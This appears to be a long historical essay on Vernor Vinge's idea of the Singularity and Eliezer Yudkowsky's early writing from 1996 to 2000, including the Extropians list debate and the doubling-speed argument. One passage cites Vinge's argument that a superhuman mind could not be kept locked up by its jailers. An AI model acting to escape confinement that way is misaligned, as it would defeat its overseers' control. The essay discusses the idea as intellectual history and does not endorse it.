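# Vernor Vinge's Unpredictable Singularity and Eliezer Yudkowsky's Writing, 1996 to 2000

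## What Vinge claimed about the limits of prediction

The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which people's existing models of the future fail. He first published the idea in 1983, in a column for the magazine *Omni*, and argued for it at length in 1993. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, came across it as a teenager and built his first essays on it between 1996 and 2000. Both men thought that something about the future becomes unforeseeable once smarter minds exist, but it is harder to say how much, because Vinge made stronger and weaker versions of the claim over fifteen years.

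Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, gave up his professorship in 2000 to write full-time. He published his first story in 1965 and collected the best of his early work in *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987). His novels *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) and *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) both keep the Singularity at a distance. According to SF Encyclopedia, the characters in *Marooned in Realtime* skip over the period in which it seems to have happened.

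Yudkowsky published "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996. Two years later he described his training as mainly in computer programming, with cognitive science second. He said he wanted to build a superhuman mind as well as write about one.

The Extropians list was a 1990s email list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Yudkowsky announced and defended his essays there. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to have Vinge's idea properly critiqued. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, 13 did so, Vinge replied, and an open debate followed on the list from 6 to 20 September.

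Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Goertzel (2015) and others now call it the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky wrote its early texts, including *Creating Friendly AI* (2001).

| Year | Text | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Column in *Omni* | Vinge |
| 1986 | *Marooned in Realtime* | Vinge |
| 1987 | Story commentary in *True Names and Other Dangers* | Vinge |
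| 1992 | *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Vinge |
| 1993 | *The Coming Technological Singularity* | Vinge |
| 1996 | "Staring into the Singularity" | Yudkowsky |
| 1998 | Comments, replies and debate on the Extropians list | Vinge, Yudkowsky, Hanson and others |
| 2000 | First Singularity Institute texts | Yudkowsky |
| 2001 | *Creating Friendly AI* | Yudkowsky |

### A novelist's problem

Writers of "hard" science fiction try to keep to what science allows. They extrapolate from present technology and work out what people would do with future technology. This method breaks down if the future technology includes a mind smarter than the writer's, because the writer would have to invent thoughts beyond the writer's own ability. Vinge recalled in his 1987 story commentary that he ran into this problem early in his career.

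The general argument came later. In a 2001 interview with *Locus* magazine, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*, Vinge said he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It occurred to him there that things would change very soon after anyone built a human-equivalent intelligence, and that what followed would be "in some sense unknowable" because people would no longer be the source of new ideas.

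Vinge's *Omni* column of January 1983, about 900 words long, makes the claim in its starkest form. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote that the coming transition would be as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and that the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". His evidence came from his own trade. He thought that realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future had become impossible, and that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

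Vinge repeated this observation ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), writing that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place unknowable things millions of years away. Now their careful extrapolations led to the unknowable in the near future, and even a civilisation spread over a few planets seemed to lie beyond the wall.

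This is fairly weak evidence about the future because it only shows what one profession found hard to imagine. Novelists also face a constraint that forecasters don't, since a novel needs characters whose motives readers can follow. A writer might be unable to create a convincing superhuman character and still be able to say something true about how much energy such a being would use. Vinge needed an argument that didn't depend on the requirements of fiction, and he tries to give one in most of the 1993 essay.

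### The argument of the 1993 essay

Vinge gave the essay as a talk at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He saw four ways to get there:

- Researchers might build computers that are awake and smarter than people.
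- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge called the approach through networks and interfaces intelligence amplification (IA). He thought it was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest design problems in humans. Having several routes also made him more confident about the outcome. Someone who thinks machine intelligence is impossible would still have to argue against the other routes.

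Vinge based his dates on extrapolating the steady improvement in computer hardware over previous decades. An acquaintance, Charles Platt, had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He acknowledged that it was uncertain how far computers were from matching the human brain. At a workshop in August 1992, a minority of the participants had put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while most thought parity was ten to forty years off. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If they were right, Vinge wrote, there might never be a Singularity.

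The argument for runaway intelligence is about speed. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can try things out in the world. Humans can try things out in their heads, by asking what would happen if, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such trials much faster again would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and animals. Progress can also improve intelligence itself, so each better mind speeds up the design of the next, and the wait between them shrinks. Some people think that the brain has a physical trick no computer has yet. Damien Broderick, in *Excerpts from The Spike*, quotes Vinge's reply that engineers will learn the trick eventually, and that the question then is what they, or the machine, will build five months after that.

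Vinge offered no equation or measure of progress. He expected the transition to go faster than any earlier technical revolution. He said he had only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or a day afterwards.

How foreseeable a superhuman mind's behaviour would be depends heavily on what kind of mind the runaway produces. Vinge distinguished two kinds while arguing that people could not keep such a mind locked up. *Weak superhumanity* is a human-like mind that only runs faster. His example is a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, so a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of their time. *Strong superhumanity* is a mind that is better in kind, though Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what he meant. He asked the reader to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed and to consider whether a thousand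 years of dog life would ever add up to one human insight.

Given records and enough patience, a person could in principle retrace the thoughts of a weakly superhuman mind, though keeping up with it would be hard. A strongly superhuman mind might take steps that no amount of patience would recover. The claim that the future is closed to human understanding therefore depends mostly on strong superhumanity, which Vinge was less able to define. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence used the weak model, and said that "our best guesses" about the later world would come from thinking about the strong one. He made some guesses himself, despite the claim that people could not understand that world. He thought strongly superhuman beings would probably communicate at widely varying rates, some far above speech, and might copy and merge parts of themselves.

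### What Vinge took from von Neumann and Good

Vinge acknowledged that others had described a singularity before him. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, in a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, recalled a conversation about ever-accelerating technology and the appearance of "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people know them. On Vinge's reading, von Neumann had the word and the idea of a break in history, but not the cause. Von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress going very fast, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, Vinge expected only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He made the same distinction in the *Locus* interview, saying that von Neumann's unknowable future was much like his own, except that his own came about because technology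 had made something smarter than people.

The British statistician I. J. Good had already described the cause in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion." The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not gone on to its disturbing part. He wrote that such a machine would not be anyone's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

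Vinge's main contribution was to connect two earlier ideas. He used Good's intelligence explosion to explain the break in human history that von Neumann had described. He also added routes to superhuman intelligence that don't involve machines.

### Three claims that can come apart

Commenting in Hanson's 1998 discussion, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people were using "the singularity" to mean at least three different things. *Verticality* is the claim that technological change at some point becomes extremely fast. *Superintelligence* is the claim that minds greater than human will come into existence. *Unpredictability* is the claim that people cannot know what the world will be like afterwards, which is much stronger than saying they know little about it now. Bostrom thought Vinge seemed to believe all three. Combining these claims makes the idea ambiguous, because if superintelligence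 arrives and change is very fast but the results turn out to be foreseeable, it is unclear whether there has been no Singularity or one that Vinge was mistaken about.

Vinge's claims about superhuman minds, very fast change and an unforeseeable future can be held separately, as his own precursors show. Von Neumann, as Ulam remembered him, described very fast change and an unforeseeable future without superhuman minds. Good described superhuman minds and very fast change but didn't claim that the result would be beyond human understanding.

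Other combinations are just as coherent. Superintelligence could arrive slowly. In notes added to *Technological Singularity* in 2003, Vinge (2013) distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the transition takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or perhaps more than a century. Very fast change could also come without any mind smarter than a person. Sandberg (2009) reviewed mathematical models of the singularity and concluded that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once mental capital can be copied. A copied worker need not be smarter than the original. The future could also become unintelligible slowly. In the list debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Damien Sullivan imagined human beings dissolving into a soup of thinking abilities, a future no novelist could write about, while an economist recorded "nothing more than a modest increase in GNP".

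Each claim therefore needs its own support, and some had more than others. Hanson challenged Verticality with two historical facts. Progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years without human brains getting faster, and computers had become vastly faster over the last century with little increase in the rate of progress. Hal Finney replied that there might be a threshold, and that computers had not yet added enough to the world's total thinking to matter. That is possible, but it makes the claim very hard to test in advance. Hanson estimated that even under Finney's assumptions the economy might end up doubling every two years, and he wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

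Vinge didn't defend Verticality strongly. In the reply that Hanson quoted in his post *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), Vinge called it "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, and he supported it mostly by analogy with the past. Bostrom was least convinced by Unpredictability. He thought, for instance, that one could predict with reasonable confidence that a superintelligence would begin to colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If even one such prediction is sound, Unpredictability in its absolute form is false, though most of what people would want to know about such a future might still be impossible to predict.

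### The restatement of September 1998

Vinge (1998) summarized his position in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, a message that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September 1998. Vinge wrote that superhuman intelligence is a plausible eventuality if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

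This claim is much weaker than the comparison to a black hole. "Less understandable" allows for degrees, and it describes forms of progress, not everything about the later world. Someone could accept both points and still make forecasts, with wider error bars. Vinge added that the two points left the shape of the post-human environment entirely open. He liked to speculate about it, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so, and he considered some scenarios more likely than others. He would have had no grounds for judging some more likely if he believed that nothing can be known about the world after the Singularity.

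He sorted the possibilities into no Singularity (or none that anyone could recognise), a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. Then, calling it foolish, he ranked his bets as of the previous morning:

1. a very hard takeoff arising from fine-grained distributed systems, meaning great numbers of small linked processors;
2. no Singularity, because people never get beyond present software engineering and fail to manage complexity;
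3. and 4. tied, intelligence amplification and "Metaman", a gradual merging of humanity and its machines into something like one organism.

The ranking mostly covers how the Singularity might arrive or fail to arrive, and less what would follow it. Vinge was far from certain that it would happen, and ranked its never happening as the second most likely outcome. He repeatedly returned to software complexity as the reason. In the 2003 notes he called it the strongest argument against the Singularity and proposed a half-joking law that the greatest possible effectiveness of software rises in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Under that law, each doubling of hardware power adds the same fixed amount to what software can do, so exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in results, and there is no runaway. He still thought 2005 to 2030 was a reasonable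 window for the Singularity.

Hanson was exasperated. He had set up the discussion on the assumption that Vinge held a specific theory, and he now concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That summary is a little unfair because it omits Vinge's second point, about understanding. Hanson had a stronger complaint that Vinge held dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast the changes would come but, as Hanson read Vinge's message, wouldn't elaborate on or defend them.

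In a further message on 19 September, which Finney and colleagues include in their selection, Vinge also conceded that the limit depends on the observer. Some contributors preferred the word "horizon", which recedes as one walks towards it. Vinge agreed that this was the better word for a person who had become greater than human. He kept "singularity" for everyone else because the change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human, which is more than the human mind had coped with before. He also doubted that identity would persist through so large a change, whereas a horizon suggests that the same traveller carries on walking. One could call a child an enhanced embryo, he wrote, but the horizon image doesn't seem to fit.

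Yudkowsky did not treat Vinge's wording as binding. That same month, Hanson tried to hold the debate to Vinge's own concept. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998) that Vinge had noticed the Singularity, not invented it. Yudkowsky wrote that he was asking about "*Earth's* Singularity".

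## From a library book to "Staring into the Singularity"

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 7 September post to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (1998) said that he found Vinge's idea in a library copy of Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987). In the second paragraph of page 47, he read that history was heading for a singularity, where "extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", and that people would no longer understand the world after it. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published "Staring into the Singularity", though he said in the 1998 post that he had got large chunks of it wrong.

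He announced the essay on 18 November 1996, so he probably read the book earlier that year, when he was sixteen or had just turned seventeen.

### The sentence on page 47

Yudkowsky had already told the list much the same thing in 1996, within months of the event. The earlier account is useful because people who describe a conversion two years afterwards tend to tidy it up, and the 1998 post is a rhetorical piece that ends by adapting Oppenheimer's words about the atomic bomb. On 30 November 1996, Hal Finney wrote on the list that Vinge had invented the term "Singularity" in *Marooned in Realtime*. In *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, Yudkowsky (1996) replied that this might be wrong, because he had first met the term in Vinge's postscript to the story "Run, Bookworm, Run!".

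He had the title slightly wrong. The story is "Bookworm, Run!", an early piece about a chimpanzee with artificially boosted intelligence, which Vinge reprinted with a commentary in the 1987 collection. Together, the two posts place the sentence on page 47, in that commentary. The remark doesn't work as a correction of Finney, since the collection came out a year after the novel (Vinge's *Omni* column preceded both). It is still good evidence of what Yudkowsky had read, because he made it in passing and had nothing to gain by it.

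"Staring" included three quotations about characters who are smarter than their authors, which Yudkowsky copied to the list on 1 December 1996. In one of them, Vinge says that he never wrote the "important" story, the sequel about the first amplified human. He had once tried something similar, but the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story. The sequel would naturally follow "Bookworm, Run!", which is about an amplified chimpanzee, so Yudkowsky probably took this quotation from the commentary on that story too.

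Vinge's wording on page 47 revises his *Omni* column. He dropped the comparison to a black hole and the "far" in "far beyond our understanding", and added that extrapolation fails and "new models must be applied". This version is more hopeful for a reader who likes building models, because it implies that somebody could come up with new ones. Vinge still ended the sentence by saying that understanding would fail, and he didn't explain how both could be true. Yudkowsky's announcement of "Staring" took up the part about failure, though his later work on how an AI might be designed fits better with the part about new models.

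Yudkowsky was already a transhumanist when he read the library book. He wrote in 1998 that he had grown up with *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, Ed Regis's popular 1990 account of scientists and enthusiasts with plans for escaping death and the limits of the body. After reading it, he wanted to walk through his favourite science-fiction and fantasy worlds as a mind running on a computer, build his own planet, think faster, feel no pain and explore the galaxy without dying. He compared these wishes with Vinge's as a boy in the 1950s, which according to the foreword of the collection were for interstellar empires, artificial intelligence and effective immortality. Vinge had found that unlimited optimism about technology had consequences that spoiled the interstellar empires. Yudkowsky thought that his own wishes were shinier but no more imaginative, and that page 47 had spoiled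 them in the same way.

There is also a rival account of where his conviction came from, and it is the earlier of the two. In early December 1996 some members of the list accused him of worshipping the Singularity. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, did not appeal to Vinge. He argued from his own experience in three steps:

1. Reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had taught him that the work of someone smarter than oneself is almost impossible to comprehend.
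2. Designing software had taught him that being smarter in some area makes progress there much faster.
3. His own work on enhancing intelligence had convinced him that the second point holds for that field as well.

Yudkowsky concluded, "It follows that there will be a Singularity". He was even rude about Vinge's superhuman characters, saying that whenever he read them he felt he was looking straight through the page into Vinge's mind.

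The two accounts are compatible. "Yes, he's right" is how someone reacts when a claim agrees with something he already half believes. Yudkowsky may also have read the sentence first and then looked through his life for reasons. We would need something he wrote before the library visit to tell which happened. The posts do establish that Vinge gave him the concept and its name, and that by December 1996 he no longer treated Vinge as the authority for it.

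### When he read the 1993 essay

Yudkowsky's documented first contact with the idea was through the 1987 book. He could easily have also read *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the 1993 essay where Vinge made his full argument, before he wrote "Staring". Vinge allowed anyone to copy the essay, NASA kept it on a public server and *Whole Earth Review* printed a version, but that doesn't show that Yudkowsky read it. His posts of November and December 1996 point instead to Vinge's story commentary and the vocabulary of *A Fire Upon the Deep*.

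By September 1998 Yudkowsky almost certainly knew Vinge's 1993 essay. Hanson devoted that month's debate to Vinge's concept, and Yudkowsky was one of the most active participants. That year Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, offered a series of guesses about life after "Vernor Vinge's Singularity". On 18 September he wrote a mock-biblical summary of the debate, in which Vinge declares that the Singularity breaks people's models and "alters the rules so that our old theories do not apply". Yudkowsky could have taken the broken models from page 47, but the altered rules sound more like the 1993 essay, where Vinge wrote of throwing away all the previous rules.

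This leaves a gap of about two years, during which Yudkowsky adopted the idea of a runaway. Both "Staring" and the 1993 essay describe minds that build better minds at ever shorter intervals. That resemblance doesn't show that Yudkowsky borrowed from the essay in 1996, because Good had described the same feedback in 1965 and members of the Extropians list discussed it regularly.

### An essay in several versions

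In *Sites*, a message to the list, Yudkowsky (1996) announced two web pages "of interest to all humans on the planet Earth (in my humble opinion)". Two weeks later he said that he was publishing only because he had temporarily lost his creative abilities, and that he expected to get back to his real work soon.

He summarised "Staring" in the announcement as an attempt to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". It also explained why there was no point in discussing life after the Singularity, and it gave an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. The other page, "Algernon's Law", was about enhancing human intelligence with the technology of the day. Its title refers to the principle that any simple enhancement of the human mind must be a net evolutionary disadvantage, since otherwise people would already have it.

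Other parts of the 1996 text survive because Yudkowsky quoted them while defending the essay. On 3 December he copied out a definition of smartness and described the "Perceptual Transcend", a step after which everything people could once understand with effort becomes immediately obvious. These passages contain the essay's argument that a smarter mind would be incomprehensible. He admitted that he invented the Perceptual Transcend in about thirty seconds.

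The essay also contained an argument about computing speed, which has become its best-known part. In the form letter thread, Yudkowsky was trying to write a fifteen-point outline to introduce the Singularity to the general public. He had suggested the title "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough". The first point was that computers double in power every two subjective years, and he noted beside it, "The easiest argument to understand. Attention-catcher." Self-reinforcing intelligence amplification came second. Nanotechnology, which means building things atom by atom, came later because he thought it was the best way to convey the upheaval. He told people who objected to the ideas that he wanted comments on their order, and that the sole aim was to spread them to most of humanity as soon as possible.

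Yudkowsky revised "Staring" for years, so a sentence in a late version may not have been in the first. Yudkowsky (2001) opened *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, dated 27 May, by asking what happens if computing speeds double every two years and computer-based AIs are doing the research. Papworth (2005) copied the same question and the lines that follow it, almost certainly from this version, in a blog post titled *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Hanson quoted the passage on speed to the list on 18 September 1998, between the dates of the 1996 and 2001 texts.

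Yudkowsky changed the numbers as he went along. *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a message of 28 November to someone *Fortune* had interviewed on that subject, gave a "Quick Intro" to the argument with all its inputs. He put the human brain at 10^17 operations per second and current computers at 10^12, a gap of 100,000 times. Closing that gap takes between sixteen and seventeen doublings, or about 25 years at eighteen months each, which leads to late 2021. He allowed three more years for the runaway itself, which gave him a date of roughly 2025.

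| Wording | Doubling time | Computers match people | Runaway complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Quick Intro", November 1996 | 18 months | about 2022 (implied) | about 2025 |
| "Staring" as Hanson quoted it, September 1998 | 2 years | around 2035 | about 2039 (implied) |
| "Staring" as Papworth quoted it, October 2005 | 2 years | 2021 | about 2025 (implied) |

The date for parity with humans moved by fourteen years between the second and third wordings, although the reasoning stayed the same. Estimates of the brain's computing power were uncertain enough to allow this. Each tenfold change in the estimate moves the date by five years, the time needed for three and a third doublings at eighteen months each. Vinge had mentioned a minority view that hardware fell short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, which would put parity fifty years away.

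Yudkowsky didn't expect to wait for any of these dates. In 1996, when Finney called the 2025 date uncertain, Yudkowsky replied that the Singularity could well happen before the turn of the century. After giving 2021 in the later version of the essay, he added that he would like to do it sooner.

The essay found readers among people already interested in the subject. Transhuman Page's *The Singularity*, a list of links kept by Anders Sandberg, described "Staring" as dramatic, original and "somewhat irritating". Yudkowsky later declared everything he had written up to 2002 completely obsolete, which includes all the versions discussed here.

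### Doublings that add up to four years

The speed argument begins with the observation that computer speeds had doubled about every two years for decades, and that researchers thinking at an ordinary human pace had produced each doubling. In the version that Papworth quotes, Yudkowsky restates this twice, first saying that speed doubles every two years *of work*, and then every two *subjective* years of work, meaning two years as the researcher experiences them. As long as the researchers are human, the restatements describe the same rate.

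Now suppose the researchers are programs running on the computers they are trying to improve. When they first match humans, they need two calendar years to double the speed of computers. They then move onto the new machines and think twice as fast. The next doubling again takes two subjective years, but only one calendar year. After that they think four times as fast, and the following doubling takes six months.

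| Doubling | Thinking speed during the work (human = 1) | Calendar time needed | Time since parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2 | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3rd | 4 | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 4th | 8 | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 10th | 512 | 34 hours | just under 4 years |
| 20th | about 524,000 | 2 minutes | just under 4 years |

The calendar times form a geometric series, 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which sums to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If *t* is the number of years since parity, the speed at the end of each doubling is 4/(4 − *t*) times the human level. This is 2 at two years, 4 at three years and 8 at three and a half, and it grows without limit as *t* approaches 4. With doublings of eighteen months, as in the "Quick Intro", the total is three years.

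Yudkowsky noted in the essay that mathematicians call a point where a function goes to infinity a singularity. He used the word literally, for a point on a growth curve found by extrapolation, whereas Vinge had used it on page 47 as a metaphor for the place where extrapolation fails. Finney observed in 1996 that some people on the list also took the Singularity to mean an infinite rate of progress, while others took it to mean a horizon of comprehension.

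The growth also differs in kind from the one Vinge named. In 1993 he wrote of an "exponential runaway", but exponential growth has a fixed doubling time and doesn't reach infinity at any date. Vinge thought the intervals between better minds would get shorter, which makes growth faster than exponential if it goes on long enough, but he never gave a series or said how quickly the intervals would shrink.

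Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had published a mathematical version of the speed argument in 1985, in "The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence". He too reasoned that faster machines would make faster designers, and that progress would reach a limit soon after machines took over the work. Yudkowsky may have worked out his series himself or picked it up from others. He didn't mention Solomonoff when he had to defend it in 1998. Neither page 47 nor the 1993 essay contains the series, so we can't count it among the ideas he took from Vinge.

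The result depends on four assumptions:

- When computers match the brain in raw operations per second, somebody also has software that does research as well as a person.
- Every doubling takes the same amount of thinking, however many have gone before.
- Thinking is the only thing that takes time.
- No physical limit on computing speed gets in the way.

Yudkowsky's argument is fairly robust to changes in how much thought each doubling requires. If each doubling takes *r* times as much thought as the last, it takes *r*/2 times as long, instead of half as long, and the total comes to 4/(2 − *r*) years. When *r* is 1.5, the runaway takes eight years instead of four. It disappears only when *r* reaches 2, because the extra difficulty then exactly cancels the extra speed. Every doubling takes two years, and growth is exponential. Above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last.

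It is much less robust to delays that faster thinking can't shorten. In the table above, the twentieth doubling leaves two minutes to design, make and install a new generation of hardware. Suppose instead that every doubling includes a fixed six months for building equipment and making chips. The doublings then take 24 months, 15 months, 10.5 months and so on, leveling off at six. Speeds end up doubling four times as often as before, an enormous change, but they never reach infinity.

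Even if all the assumptions hold, the argument supports a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky wanted. Finney pointed out in 1996 that if everyone thinks and lives ten times as fast, progress is ten times faster by the clock but no faster for the people living through it. Yudkowsky's programs would likewise experience an ordinary research career, with computers doubling in speed every two years, forever. Only people watching from outside would see the curve go vertical. Vinge called this weak superhumanity. It produces Bostrom's "Verticality" but doesn't guarantee that anything becomes incomprehensible in kind. In his announcement, Yudkowsky promised incomprehensible minds, and to support that he needed the passages on smartness. He acknowledged this in the essay, calling the projection pessimistic because it improved only the speed of thought, not its quality.

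### Hanson's objection

On 18 September 1998 Hanson quoted the passage to the list and called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. He read it as claiming that the time computers take to double in speed depends on how much computing, by brains and machines together, goes into the task. He wasn't sure whether this meant all of humanity's computing or only the part used for hardware research, so he tested both readings. The exchange is among the posts that Finney and colleagues contributed to the published selection.

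If the model counts all of humanity, it doesn't fit history. The human population grew enormously over long periods in which computer hardware didn't improve. The population had also tripled since 1930, but doubling times had not shortened to match. Hanson also asked why the model left out animal brains.

Counting only hardware researchers doesn't help much. Hanson believed that the pace of doubling had not risen in proportion to their number over the previous half-century, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He doubted that hiring twice as many next year would halve the doubling time, or that a large staff of computer researchers in 1700 could have much shortened the very long doubling times of that period.

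Part of this objection misses Yudkowsky's argument, which is about faster researchers, not more of them. Two people can duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results, whereas one person who thinks twice as fast gets through the same steps in half the time. But Hanson's point about numbers does weaken the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. If keeping the pace steady required more and more people, each doubling must have required more thought than the last.

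The force of this objection depends on how fast the research force grew. Suppose, for illustration, that it doubled every ten years while computer speeds doubled every two. Each doubling of speed then took about 15 percent more work than the previous one. With *r* at 1.15, the runaway takes 4.7 years instead of 4. To cancel the runaway, the research force would have had to double every two years, as fast as computer speeds did. So this objection alone slows the runaway but does not prevent it.

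The example of 1700 is more serious. Besides hours of thought, researchers of that time lacked precise machine tools, an electrical industry and a theory of semiconductors. Somebody had to build or discover these things out in the world before anyone could make a fast computer. If later doublings also depend on experiments and factories, the calendar times eventually stop shrinking and the infinity goes away.

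Damien Sullivan disputed Yudkowsky's premise that the doublings up to that time were the work of "constant, unenhanced minds". He pointed out that chip designers use computers to lay out and simulate circuits, so each generation of chips already helps to design the next. Finney had made the same point in 1996, adding that this feedback is why progress is exponential. Sullivan agreed that the next step was to take more of the work away from the human brain, but he didn't see why progress would then become explosive instead of staying exponential.

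One could answer him on Yudkowsky's behalf that a tool speeds up only part of a job. As long as a person has to do the rest at human speed, each improvement in tools helps less, but this limit no longer applies once a machine does the whole job. That seems to me a good reason to think the past is a poor guide, but it doesn't establish what the new pace would be. Yudkowsky returned to the problem in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), where he asked how much Intel's engineers would slow down if they had only the computers of 1998. He said he couldn't answer, but that it would be wrong to guess that they would fall all the way back to the 1998 rate of progress.

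### An illustration and a forecast

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson the same day and gave up most of the literal argument. He wrote that he had meant the passage as an introduction to explosive growth and an illustration of it, not as a technical argument. He said it wasn't plausible as an actual scenario. He saw no justification for continuing the doublings forever, or for assuming that AIs would have exactly the abilities of human researchers. The passage also left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in intelligence itself, which he expected to produce several sharp spikes in progress.

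Yudkowsky had already said the same thing when the essay was ten days old, so he was probably not just backing down under criticism. After setting out the "Quick Intro" in November 1996, he called its arguments "actually totally implausible". He thought they were too optimistic, because a dish of bacteria that keeps doubling doesn't outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic, because bacteria can't think. Two days later he told the list that the doubling argument was there to catch attention, which is consistent with this.

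But Yudkowsky also gave dates. In the message that mentions bacteria, he wrote that human history would end in less than thirty years, and the opening lines of the essay's later version gave a year for parity with no warning beside it. Readers could reasonably take these dates as a forecast, as Papworth did. He compared the forecast to a joke projection in which Elvis impersonators make up a third of the world's population by 2019. The comparison is a good argument against extending a curve without asking what drives it, but Yudkowsky had at least named a mechanism, that the researchers get faster, which the Elvis projection lacks.

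He wanted to keep the passage as a "least-case argument", his term for a scenario that reality would at least match in drama. I don't think that works, because a scenario is a minimum only if everything it leaves out would speed things up, and this one also leaves out manufacturing delays and rising difficulty, which would slow things down. He had also just admitted that the doublings might not continue.

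More generally, he argued from positive feedback. Once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made, and he said that anyone who works with such processes knows they run to extremes. But compound interest is positive feedback too, and it produces steady exponential growth. An explosion requires the doubling time to keep falling, and Hanson and Sullivan doubted that it would.

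Yudkowsky ultimately gave a personal reason for expecting the Singularity: "I, personally, think I can do it." He wrote that with computing power equal to one human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could have a superhuman intelligence running within five years. The Singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. With much less computing power it might take ten years, and a substantial fraction of the existing internet would be enough.

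Nobody on the list could check that, and his own view had changed a lot in a short time. In December 1996 he had doubted that an unenhanced human could design anything as complex as an AI, so he had put enhancing human intelligence first. Vinge's doubts were also still about software. The speed argument doesn't address this problem, because it applies only after someone has written the program.

The argument that remains is conditional. If machines do all of the research, and they think faster as the hardware gets faster, then the past pace of human research doesn't limit how fast later progress can be. This doesn't require speed to become infinite. If each doubling still took two years of the machines' own thinking time for just ten doublings after parity, computers would be about a thousand times faster in under four calendar years, compared with twenty at the old rate. Whether that would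 hold for ten doublings, or even two, depends on how much further progress each gain in thinking produces. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, written long after the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky calls this the returns on cognitive reinvestment and treats it as the key issue.

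## Why a smarter mind could not be modelled

Even if Yudkowsky's speed argument is sound, it covers only minds that think as people do, but faster. To argue that nobody could understand what follows the Singularity, he and Vinge needed a reason why some minds differ in kind from human ones. Vinge mostly offered analogies. In September 1998, in a passage that Hanson quoted back to the list, Yudkowsky wrote that Vinge's paradigm was correct but too abstract to debate. He thought that unless somebody turned it into a specific model with assumptions people could challenge, the two sides were just "battling analogies, which is basically unresolvable". He wanted to base the claim of unknowability on how minds work.

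### Dogs, goldfish and merged selves

Vinge argues persuasively that intelligence takes more than speed, using the example of a dog's mind that runs very fast and still never reaches a human insight. He then suggests that a strongly superhuman mind would be to people what people are to the dog, but the example doesn't support this because it only describes a gap below humans. He adds in parentheses that a dog's mind might do better if somebody cleverly rewired it first. That would make the dog's problem the design of its brain, but he doesn't say what the design lacks or whether human brains lack something comparable.

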